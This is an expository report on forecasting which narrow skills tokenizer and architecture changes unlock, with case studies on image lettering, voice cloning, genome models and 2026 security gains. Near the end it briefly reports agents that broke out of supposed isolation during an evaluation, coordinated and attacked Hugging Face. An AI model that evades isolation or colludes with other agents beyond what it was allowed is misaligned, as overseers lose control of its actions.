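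These changes to the recipe were modest compared with a new tokenizer or architecture. This kind of monitor also requires knowing which component comes before the skill, and nobody knows that for most skills.

### What an old trend can say about a new design

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that a trend can carry over to a new design. It uses more than 6,000 checkpoints to plot models' loss on general text against their loss on nine tests of common sense and knowledge. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the tokenizer or replacing a transformer with Mamba had little effect. For such tests, a forecaster who can predict a new design's loss on general text can apparently reuse the old curve.

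That conclusion doesn't extend to every narrow skill. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only subword tokenizers, included no tests of letters or copying, and averaged results across tests for their main comparisons. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, Mamba models matched transformers at predicting text but not at looking up phone numbers. A curve fitted on transformers to predict phone-number recall from loss would have been badly wrong for Mamba.

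Even forecasts of average loss need care when the tokenizer changes. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models that group bytes into patches and 320 models with fixed tokenizers. They found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on how much text each token held, while the best ratio of bytes to parameters stayed nearly constant, at about 60 in one set of experiments. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, which would mean only 20 bytes per parameter with one-byte tokens but 240 with 12-byte patches. Developers can carry a scaling rule over to a new tokenizer if they measure data in bytes, but the rule still predicts average loss and not spelling.

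A new architecture can also change the slope of the curve. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) summarises experiments in which Tay and colleagues trained different architectures on the same language data and found that the ranking of the architectures changed with scale. The ranking can also depend on the task. Baherwani and colleagues gave several architectures a puzzle in which each output bit depended on a few fixed input bits. MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed connections between positions, learned the puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer, while Mamba made almost no progress. On another puzzle, in which the model had to work out the rule from context, the transformer did best.

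Scale can eventually make up for a poor design only if the design hides information rather than destroying it. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, argue that re-encoding data reversibly leaves the exponents of a scaling law unchanged. An encoding that destroys information the task needs raises the lowest loss a model can reach, and more data can't lower it. Their vision and speech experiments fit this account. Their language experiments are harder to interpret, because the damaged data had fewer distinct tokens to predict, which lowered the measured loss.

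Software can always turn subword tokens back into letters, so subword tokenization should delay learning to spell but not prevent it, and PaLM did learn to spell. But if an image generator's frozen text encoder discards spelling, enlarging the rest of the system can't restore it. The generator can only relearn spellings from its training images.

Liu and colleagues' spelling test shows how large the error can be. An S-shaped curve through T5's scores on the most common words, 14% at 250 million parameters and 66% at 11 billion, reaches 97% at roughly 800 billion. This forecast is crude because it rests on only two points, and PaLM needed far fewer parameters. But the byte-level ByT5 reached 97% with less than a two-thousandth of the parameters the curve implies. The T5 trend gave a rough estimate of how much scale spelling would take with the same tokenization, and it could not be used to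 predict the effect of changing it.

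## How can one forecast the skills that a planned design change will unlock?

To forecast the effect of a planned design change, a forecaster has to study the component that will change. Forecasters inside a laboratory are best placed to do this because they learn of the plans early and can run small experiments. They can combine methods that researchers used separately for spelling, recall and parity.

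### From a component to a written forecast

The forecaster begins by listing what each component discards. A subword tokenizer hides letters, a fixed-size memory loses details of long texts, and an image autoencoder blurs thin strokes. If it is unclear what a component discards, the forecaster can train a probe to rebuild the component's input from its output. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) did this with CLIP and similar models in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. CLIP's caption vectors poorly preserved relations between objects, counts, negations and which property belonged to which object. The probes' success at rebuilding captions also predicted the models' success at matching captions with pictures. Kamath and colleagues concluded that being able to recover a caption from its vector was necessary for these skills but not sufficient.

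Each kind of information a model loses suggests skills that depend on it. Hidden letters affect spelling, rhyme and anagrams, while lost details affect copying and recall. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) provide a partial checklist in *Tasklets*, with 16 small tasks in seven groups, including recall, copying, counting and state tracking. They trained 24 designs with only 150,000 to 200,000 parameters each, and one run took about seven minutes on a consumer graphics card. Transformers did well at recall and copying but scored near zero on state tracking, so success at one skill is weak evidence of success at another. A forecaster would have to add tasks about spelling and pictures, which the checklist lacks.

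The next step is to test the old and new components on their own. For a text encoder, this can be a spelling test such as WikiSpell. For an autoencoder, it means compressing and restoring a photograph of a sign, then checking whether the sign is still legible.

If the new component does better, the forecaster trains a matched pair of small but complete models on the same data, tuning both with equal care and running each with several random seeds. The repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across three runs of one design with 1.2 billion parameters. A 0.3-point gain in that average from a single run would therefore be weak evidence of a real improvement.

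The forecaster then asks whether larger models, better data or tools would supply the skill anyway. The answer affects how much the design change matters, but not what the matched pair will show. If next year's larger model will spell well with the old tokenizer, a new tokenizer only makes the skill arrive sooner.

Finally, the forecaster writes down the change, the skill, the test, the expected gain and a probability. Past failures give a starting point for the probability. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 changes to the transformer, all but one of which came with a published claim of improvement. Only two clearly raised average test scores at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those made training collapse at 3 billion. The claims were of general improvement, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each change. A narrow forecast deserves a much higher probability if a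 component test supports it, but not if it rests only on a plausible mechanism.

### Lettering in images, forecast as if in mid-2022

In June 2022, Google had just published Imagen, which used the frozen T5-XXL encoder, and ByT5 had been out for a year. A forecaster at Google could have run the spelling test that Liu and colleagues published that December. T5-XXL would have scored 66% on the most common words and 65% on the rarest, while ByT5-XXL would have scored 98% on both.

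To turn these scores into a forecast for pictures, suppose that a generator writes a word correctly only if the encoder supplies its spelling and the rest of the generator draws the letters properly. If *s* is the encoder's spelling score and *r* the chance of drawing a known spelling correctly, then

accuracy = *s* × *r*

gain = *r* × (*s*_new − *s*_old)

The forecaster could have estimated *r* by asking Imagen to write only words that T5-XXL spelled correctly. If the forecaster instead guessed that *r* was between 70% and 95%, the formula would give a gain of 22 to 30 percentage points on common words and 23 to 31 on rare ones.

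Other sources of spelling should have widened that range. Very large language models such as PaLM had already been built, but one big enough to spell reliably would have needed a lot of compute as a text encoder. Captioned training pictures were a more plausible source. Liu and colleagues inspected some and found that the lettering matched the caption in around 60% of cases. A generator could learn some words from such pictures, especially common ones, which would leave less for a new encoder to add.

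A reasonable forecast might have read: "If we replace T5-XXL with a byte-level encoder of similar size and train both generators on the same pictures, accuracy on one-word signs will rise by 15 to 35 points (80% probability). The rise will be larger for rare words (70%)."

The matched generators gained more than 25 points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones, which is consistent with the forecast. The paper's headline gains, probably measured against the longer-trained Imagen-AR, were 19 and 36 points, so the gain on rare words falls just outside the forecast range. Because this forecast is a reconstruction by someone who knows the result, it shows only that the arithmetic gives roughly the right size of effect.

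The headline figures also show where the formula is inaccurate. In the table, the implied score uses the value of *r* that fits the new generator's result, and all figures are percentages.

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL's spelling score in text | 66 | 65 |
| Old generator's accuracy, implied by the formula | 63 | 55 |
| Old generator's accuracy, measured | 75 | 47 |
| New generator's accuracy, measured | 94 | 83 |

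The old generator did better on common words than its encoder had done in the spelling test, so the encoder's score is not a strict ceiling. Captions probably taught the generator some of the missing spellings, and the picture test was more lenient because it ignored capitalisation. The generator did worse on rare words than the formula implies. The decoder in the spelling test had practised on 10,000 examples, whereas the generator had to learn to use the encoder's information from captioned pictures.

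The new generator's encoder conveyed nearly every spelling, but the generator still got 6% of common words and 17% of rare ones wrong. Most of these errors must have come from drawing the letters, so a forecast that a new encoder would solve lettering would have been wrong.

The forecaster should also have listed what the new encoder lacked. ByT5 was trained on much less English than T5, which was a reason to expect the weaker understanding of prompts that raters later noticed.

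### Do small tests predict what large models do?

Training a matched pair at full size would cost too much for most planned changes, so the procedure depends on small models. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial tasks that take little compute can identify good designs. They trained 21 two-block designs on six tasks. In one task, the model had to compress a sequence into a single vector and then rebuild it. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

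Within a family of related designs, those with higher average scores on the small tasks also predicted ordinary text better at larger scale. The relationship was noisier across families. Scores on the memorisation task hardly varied and had no visible relationship with the larger models' results.

These correlations are with perplexity, so they don't show that a small recall test predicts recall in a large model. The ranking of designs also depended on tokenization. When Poli and colleagues trained models on bytes, the ordinary transformer fell behind the alternatives at every computing budget. A laboratory that plans to change both its tokenizer and its architecture should therefore test the two changes together.

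Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested more specific skills. One of five artificial tasks gives a model a shuffled set of links and asks which item comes *k* links after another, with no written working. The tasks led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which mix each token's vector *h* with those of the three tokens before it:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

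Each *w* is a set of learned weights. This addition takes little compute, and in small transformers it at least doubled the number of links a model could follow. But when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a typical size for academic experiments, the benefit was mostly hard to distinguish from noise. Changing the random seed alone could move test scores by 2 to 4 points.

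A sequel, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), reports 64 larger training runs. The table compares some findings from models with at most 100 million parameters to results at the two larger scales. "Linear models" are the fixed-memory designs described earlier, such as linear attention and Mamba.

| Finding in small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
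|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| Among linear models, they help the simplest most | Not visible | Confirmed in almost every case |
| With them, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | Differences within the noise | Confirmed |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from a text | Visible, but less convincing | Confirmed |
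| Linear models are slower to learn reasoning over several links | All models failed | Nearly all models still guessed |

An 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% less training text to reach the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score. A retrieval result is closer to a forecast of a single skill. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years among 500 tokens of unrelated text and asked models for one of the years. Transformers answered at least 99.5% of questions correctly. Linear models scored between 72% and 98%, even though they matched or beat transformers on general benchmarks.

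This is good evidence that small artificial tests can reveal differences that medium-sized experiments on web text miss. However, the same researcher designed the tasks, made the predictions and chose which ones to score. The last prediction in the table is also untested on web text, because even runs costing about $100,000 each did not produce enough of the skill to compare designs.

The results of Zhao, Lu and colleagues suggest that forecasters can predict whether a change will help at another model size more confidently than they can predict which changes will help most. Each of the nine modifications that they trained successfully at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters either helped at both sizes or hurt at both. But among the seven that helped, the ranking by benefit at one size did not predict the ranking at the other (the rank correlation was −0.27).

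Tests on small models are similarly limited as a guide to choices about training data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through its data than after 24, while one with 80 million did better after 24. Measuring the small model more precisely would not have helped predict the larger model's result, because the better number of passes changed with size.

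A small model can be informative even when its answers are no better than guesses. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models' losses responded to changes in training data much as large models' losses did, including on two tests where the small models scored at chance. Forecasters should therefore record both a model's accuracy and the probability it assigns to the right answer. It is less clear whether this works for changes in architecture.

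### When the pair differs in more than one way

Even a carefully matched comparison can lead forecasters to credit the wrong component. Gated DeltaNet, a linear model, corrects what its memory already holds before adding new information, while the simpler gated linear attention just fades old information and adds the new. Allen-Zhu compared improved versions of both, with the same amount of memory and the same division of parameters. Gated DeltaNet led at every size, by up to 1.1 points on general tests. After both received Canon layers, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

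The correction step apparently helped mainly by mixing information from neighbouring tokens, which a much simpler component could also do. Forecasters should be wary when a new design's lead over the old one shrinks after both models receive the same simple addition. To test for this, they can list everything the new component does and add the simplest version of each function to the old design.

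Unequal tuning can have the same effect. Allen-Zhu cites earlier research on new optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training. Their inventors claimed to cut training by 29% to 50%, but once researchers tuned the old method properly, the reduction was at most 9% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. If the gain keeps shrinking as the old design receives more tuning, the original comparison was unfair.

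### When two bottlenecks lie in series

Suppose an image generator's encoder conveys the spelling of 60% of words, and its autoencoder keeps letters legible in only 5% of pictures, so about 3% of words come out right. A perfect encoder would raise this to only 5%, and the forecaster might wrongly conclude that spelling information hardly matters. With an autoencoder that keeps letters legible 95% of the time, the same encoder change would raise accuracy from 57% to 95%.

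In 2022, a better text encoder might have shown no benefit if it had been tested on small print with certain image generators. These generators built pictures from image tokens, which represent small areas of a picture with codes from a fixed list. *OCR-VQGAN* (2022) describes a system designed to preserve text in this format, but even that system could restore only sufficiently large letters. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem because their generators drew pixels directly and had to write only one prominent word.

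The forecaster can find a second bottleneck by giving the later component a perfect input. If a photograph of a sign becomes illegible after the autoencoder compresses and restores it, no text encoder can fix the lettering. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test. When autoencoders shrank pictures 16-fold in each direction, the weaker ones blurred characters and merged their strokes. At 32-fold, competing systems left the characters unrecognisable. Where both components look weak, the forecaster needs four small models: one with neither component repaired, one with only the text encoder repaired, one with only the autoencoder repaired, and one with both repaired.

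The effect of one bottleneck can also depend on others. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 similar transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters to study how four design choices affect performance on long texts. These included whether some layers could attend only to nearby text and whether attention heads shared keys and values to save memory. Restricting attention lowered the score on a long-text benchmark by 1.1 points in a model without sharing, but by an average of 9 points in models with sharing. Three or more unfavourable choices together could lower the score by up to 47%.

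Counting the unfavourable design choices predicted long-text scores better than giving each choice its own weight. A forecaster who tested one change at a time would have seen mostly small effects. Reversing one unfavourable choice may therefore help little or a lot, depending on which others remain.

### When the gain also needs scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the other changes studied, such as new ways of marking token positions, saved about the same proportion of computation throughout the range.

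A gap that widens from one size to the next is a sign that a small experiment understates the eventual gain. Detecting this trend requires matched pairs at three or more sizes, and projecting it far beyond them is still risky. Gains from separate changes may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined 7.9-fold saving from a set of improvements, whereas multiplying each improvement's separate effect predicted 21.7-fold.

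Sometimes neither small model learns the skill, and both score at chance. The experiment then doesn't show whether the design is useless or needs more scale. Training both models on artificial data with many examples of the skill may reveal a difference, as it did for Allen-Zhu's chains of links. That would show which design learns the skill more easily, but not how large a model must be to learn it from ordinary text.

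### When nobody has listed the skill

A forecaster can't test for a skill they haven't thought of, and familiar benchmarks may not reveal it. Allen-Zhu's linear models scored nearly 100% at finding an artificial sentence containing a "magic number" in 500 tokens of text, yet some often failed with ordinary birth years. The artificial sentence was easier to remember because it stood out. Overall loss can be just as misleading. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with one that scores each token separately, loss rose by only 2.4%, but average test accuracy fell by 16 points.

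One sign of an unlisted skill is a large difference between the two models on a small group of tokens. The forecaster can sort tokens by how much the new design improves their prediction and look for what the top ones have in common. Arora and colleagues used a similar comparison to trace the weakness of convolution models to poor recall.

This search works only if the skill matters for the text used to test the models. Some skills appear after a later stage of training, such as the extra training that prepares a model for long texts. Bertsch and colleagues found that losses and benchmark scores from before that stage predicted long-text performance poorly. They therefore ran a short version of the stage on models trained on only 140 billion tokens. The difference in long-text performance between the two designs they followed further persisted as initial training continued.

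## Have design changes already produced harmful skills suddenly?

Design changes probably helped AI systems learn to forge documents and clone voices, both of which people already do for fraud. But the developers either changed the training data at the same time or kept the design secret, so nobody has shown that a new design was enough by itself. Researchers have published better evidence about design for genome models, which learn from DNA, and no known harm has followed. The largest gains in computer security and cryptography came in 2026, and no public evidence shows that a new architecture caused them.

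### Forged receipts and identity papers

In December 2022, Liu and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that better lettering could help people make "fake signs" and other misleading images. They expected digital signatures and education about misinformation to be important defences. They named the skill, the design change that would improve it and a likely misuse, but gave no date and did not mention receipts or identity documents.

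A receipt is harder to forge than a sign because it contains much more text. Suppose a receipt has 50 words and numbers, and errors are independent. A generator that gets each word or number right 95% of the time will produce a flawless receipt about 8% of the time, while one that gets each right 99% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. Forgery can therefore become practical quite suddenly even if lettering improves steadily.

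OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o on 25 March 2025. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a safety document published that day, attributed the generator's new abilities to its design, which was autoregressive, whereas DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 used diffusion. OpenAI published no matched comparison of the two designs, and the diffusion-based Qwen-Image later rendered English text in images almost as accurately as GPT-4o.

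OpenAI listed three abilities that brought new risks: altering a picture supplied by the user, producing photorealistic images, and following detailed instructions, which included writing text. All three are useful to a forger, but OpenAI did not mention forged receipts or identity papers. Its examples of harm were pictures that could hurt the people shown in them and instructions for making weapons.

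Within days, users noticed that GPT-4o could make fake receipts. One argued in a post from 29 March, reproduced by DESIblitz, that companies could no longer accept pictures as proof. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* described fake bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that AI-generated receipts also had honest uses, such as teaching financial literacy, and that the company acted against users who broke its rules.

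The best figures on what followed come from AppZen, whose software checks expense claims. AppZen found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents submitted in 2024, according to ICAEW (2025), a British accountants' body. The share was still zero in March 2025. It was about 14% by September, according to the Financial Times article *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports* (Criddle, 2025), and 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

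The timing suggests that the new image generators were responsible. GPT-4o had been available as a language model since May 2024, but the fakes appeared only after it could generate images. Expense software companies also told Criddle that new image models from OpenAI and Google had caused the influx. However, lettering, photorealism and picture editing all improved in the same release, so we can't tell from the figures how much lettering contributed. AppZen may also have become better at recognising AI-generated receipts.

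AI's rising share of fake receipts doesn't necessarily mean more fraud, because many employees who used to make fakes from templates may have switched to AI. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes AppZen's co-founder as saying that fakes of all kinds remain "an extremely small percentage" of submitted receipts. The sums are also small. The AppZen data in PYMNTS cover 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total, or about $100 each, compared with $182 for the older template-based fakes.

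A survey by Emburse, another expense software company, found that 40% of American employees had used AI to make a fake receipt. That apparently includes 6% who had only recreated a lost receipt. Even without them, the figure is hard to reconcile with AppZen's few hundred employees. Both companies sell products that they say control the problem.

Official statistics are less specific. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Scammers also used fake identification documents, according to an FBI announcement in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, but the bureau gave no separate figure for losses from them. The FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data can't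 show whether such fraud rose suddenly.

Legible lettering also created a biological danger, separate from forgery. In April 2026 OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures, such as infographics, that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made in response to deliberately dangerous requests. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice do harm. OpenAI therefore adopted the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability.

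OpenAI adapted the biology and cybersecurity tests it uses for language models to the next version of the image generator. The generator had to write its reasoning and its answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), neither of the two models OpenAI tested reached its threshold for high capability in either field, though OpenAI kept the biological precautions.

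Lettering allowed these generators to express knowledge of biology they already had in a form that a filter designed for ordinary text would miss. To anticipate such risks, a forecaster has to consider what a new skill would make possible when combined with a system's existing abilities.

OpenAI's two later system cards don't mention forged documents either. The nearest category in the tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 is "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". OpenAI found that 2.9% of the adversarial prompts in this category got an unsafe picture past one model's safeguards, and 3.3% got one past the other's. These were the highest rates of any category.

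### Voices from a three-second sample

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which can read any text aloud in a stranger's voice from three seconds of that person's speech. VALL-E predicts tokens, whereas most earlier systems predicted a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's energy at each pitch over time), which another program then turned into sound.

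The tokens come from a neural codec, a model that compresses sound. It divides each second of speech into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024, so ten seconds of speech become 6,000 codes. The first codes in each frame capture broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail.

VALL-E continues a sequence of these codes much as a language model continues text. Its prompt contains the codes of the three-second sample and the text to be read. One part of the model predicts the first code of each frame in order, and another fills in the remaining seven. The output keeps the speaker's voice because the most likely continuation of a recording is more speech by the same person.

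Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with earlier systems as follows.

| | Earlier systems | VALL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of speech | Spectrogram | Codec tokens |
| Training task | Predict a continuous signal | Predict tokens, as a language model does |
| Training data | Up to 600 hours | 60,000 hours |

Wang and colleagues thus introduced the new design and at least 100 times more data at the same time. The data included speech from more than 7,000 speakers, transcribed by a speech recognition model. They did not train a version that differed from earlier systems only in its tokens. They concluded that researchers had underestimated the value of simply adding such data.

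The size of the gain depended on the test recordings. Listeners rated how similar each system's speech was to the real speaker on a five-point scale. VALL-E scored 0.93 points higher than the best earlier system on recordings from LibriSpeech, but only 0.11 points higher on recordings from VCTK. LibriSpeech and VALL-E's training data both consist of volunteers' audiobook recordings, and this similarity may partly explain the larger gain.

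Wang and colleagues cite systems from 2018 that could already clone a voice well from three seconds of speech if the speaker resembled those in the training data. VALL-E's main advance was to clone other speakers' voices better.

Later experiments suggest that codec tokens were not essential. *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (2024) describes MELLE, which also continues a recorded sample but predicts spectrograms directly. It imitated speakers better than VALL-E and made 48% fewer word errors on one task and 64% fewer on another. Converting real recordings to spectrograms and back also preserved more of the speaker's voice than passing them through the codec VALL-E uses.

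Codec tokens therefore discard some information about the voice. So VALL-E is a poor fit for the bottleneck explanation, in which a new component gives the model information that the old one hid. The tokens more likely helped by turning speech into a form that suited existing language-model methods. A forecaster in 2022 who looked only for information missing from spectrograms would probably not have predicted VALL-E's success.

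Studies differ on whether continuous features or discrete tokens are slightly better. *Speech Synthesis From Continuous Features Using Per-Token Latent Diffusion* (2024) compared systems of both kinds. The continuous systems were competitive overall, but some of the discrete ones scored higher on an automatic measure of speaker similarity. Human listeners rated one continuous and one discrete system about as similar to the speaker as real recordings were.

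*MELD* (2026) found that MELLE and another spectrogram model trailed a codec model by 0.047 on a similarity scale where scores above 0.86 count as the same speaker. The MELD model also predicts spectrograms, but it roughly matched the codec models and made up to 2.3% fewer word errors. Evidently, a developer can build a good voice cloner with either representation. The successful systems are more alike in how they use the voice sample, which they treat as the start of a sequence to continue, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of that method from the effect of large training sets.

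Developers also kept increasing model size and training data. By 2024, some codec-based systems had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100,000 hours of speech, according to *VALL-E 2* (2024). *VALL-E 2* claims "human parity" for its own system in its subtitle.

Criminals had cloned voices before VALL-E existed. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. The misuse was therefore foreseeable, and VALL-E's developers warned that people might use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. Microsoft did not release the model, so later fraud must have relied on other systems.

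The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of the AI-related losses in its report. Cloned voices are also used in other scams, such as fake investment offers from celebrities and fraudulent payment requests from company executives, but the bureau doesn't separate these losses from those caused by AI-written messages or fake videos. Its figures are probably too low, since many victims never learn that a scam involved AI. The figures also aren't broken down by software, so the harm can't be linked to any particular design.

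### Reading DNA one letter at a time

DNA is a long sequence of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A point mutation changes only one letter but can have a large effect. Sickle-cell disease, for example, results from a single changed letter in the gene for part of haemoglobin.

Several early genome models read DNA in chunks of six letters, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible tokens. A point mutation replaces one token with another, and the token numbers don't show that five of the six letters are unchanged. An inserted letter is more disruptive because it shifts every later chunk boundary. If a T is added in front of ACGTAC GGTTCA, the sequence becomes TACGTA CGGTTC A, and none of the original tokens remain. A model that reads single nucleotides receives the same letters as before, plus the added T.

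An input split into single letters is six times as long as one split into separate six-letter chunks. In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so attention takes 36 times as much computation. Finer tokens are therefore much more practical with an architecture that handles long sequences efficiently.

Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2024) tested such an architecture in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*. Their model, Evo, has 7 billion parameters and combines many convolution-based layers with a few attention layers. Before building it, they trained about 300 smaller models that read single nucleotides, using four architectures. At every computing budget, the hybrid design they chose for Evo predicted DNA better than transformers did.

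This is good evidence that architecture matters when a model reads DNA letter by letter. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of single letters over longer chunks, because none of the models used chunks. It also measures average prediction, and the earlier results on recall show that an average can hide large differences in one skill.

Evo 2 kept Evo's single-letter input but grew to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, about 30 times as many as Evo (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The model can help predict which mutations in human genes are harmful without training on examples labeled as harmful or harmless. Single-nucleotide input suits this task, but because the model and its training data grew so much, we can't tell how much the input contributed.

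Later in 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Doctors might eventually use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. The experiment showed a new ability, but there was no series of earlier scores to show whether the gain was abrupt, and no matched model with different tokens to show whether tokenization contributed.

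To limit misuse, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data for both Evo and Evo 2. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses poorly. The same design performed well on some viruses and badly on others, depending on its training data. Single-nucleotide input may make a skill easier to learn, but the model still needs examples to learn from.

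### Computer security and cryptography in 2026

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

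The companies have not disclosed what made the discoveries possible. A new architecture, more computation, better training or longer reasoning could each have contributed, and no public experiment separates their effects. The two companies made their discoveries separately, and AI systems also proved several famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science that autumn. Both facts fit a broad improvement in mathematical reasoning better than the repair of one faulty component, but the evidence is weak because competing laboratories often adopt similar designs.

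The gains in finding software flaws are easier to see. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. These counts depend on how widely people use AI as well as how capable it is, so they can't show when any one model suddenly improved.

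Finding and exploiting a software flaw is also a broader skill than spelling. It requires reading code, forming and testing hypotheses, and working through many steps without losing track. Replacing any one known component would not provide all of these abilities.

The number of agents may also matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent alone could have missed what the group could do.

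The nearest thing to a public explanation for the gains in security and cryptography is about AI progress in general. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. That makes training computation a poor guide to what a new model can do. But algorithmic progress includes better training methods as well as new architectures, so his statement doesn't show that a change of architecture produced these gains.

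## What would early warning of harmful narrow skills require?

Laws and company policies already require developers to test some AI models for dangerous abilities. The amount of training computation, a schedule or a planned release usually triggers these tests. A change of tokenizer or architecture seldom triggers one, although some rules require developers to describe such changes.

### What sets off testing today

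Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. It must consider, among other things, the model's types of input and output, and the Act lists biological sequences as an example.

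Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories run quick tests at "trigger points", which the Code suggests defining by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation during use, or the tools available to the model. Architecture is not among these examples, but signatories may add it. Signatories also carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and repeat it before releasing a deliberate change that undermines their earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

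The Code mentions architecture mainly in describing what signatories report to the EU's AI Office. They describe each model's architecture and how it differs from their earlier models. They also report on material changes in risk, such as "novel architectures that materially improve the state of the art". Signatories can skip some duties for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, but not if a known difference in "relevant architectural details" could foreseeably raise the risk. These passages don't mention tokenizers, but the Code lists the ability to process several types of data as a possible source of risk.

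The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and large developers decide what that phrase means. The report must list the model's types of output but not its architecture, tokenizer or types of input.

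The law requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Forged receipts worth about $100 each fall far below that threshold. The threshold could change, because California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

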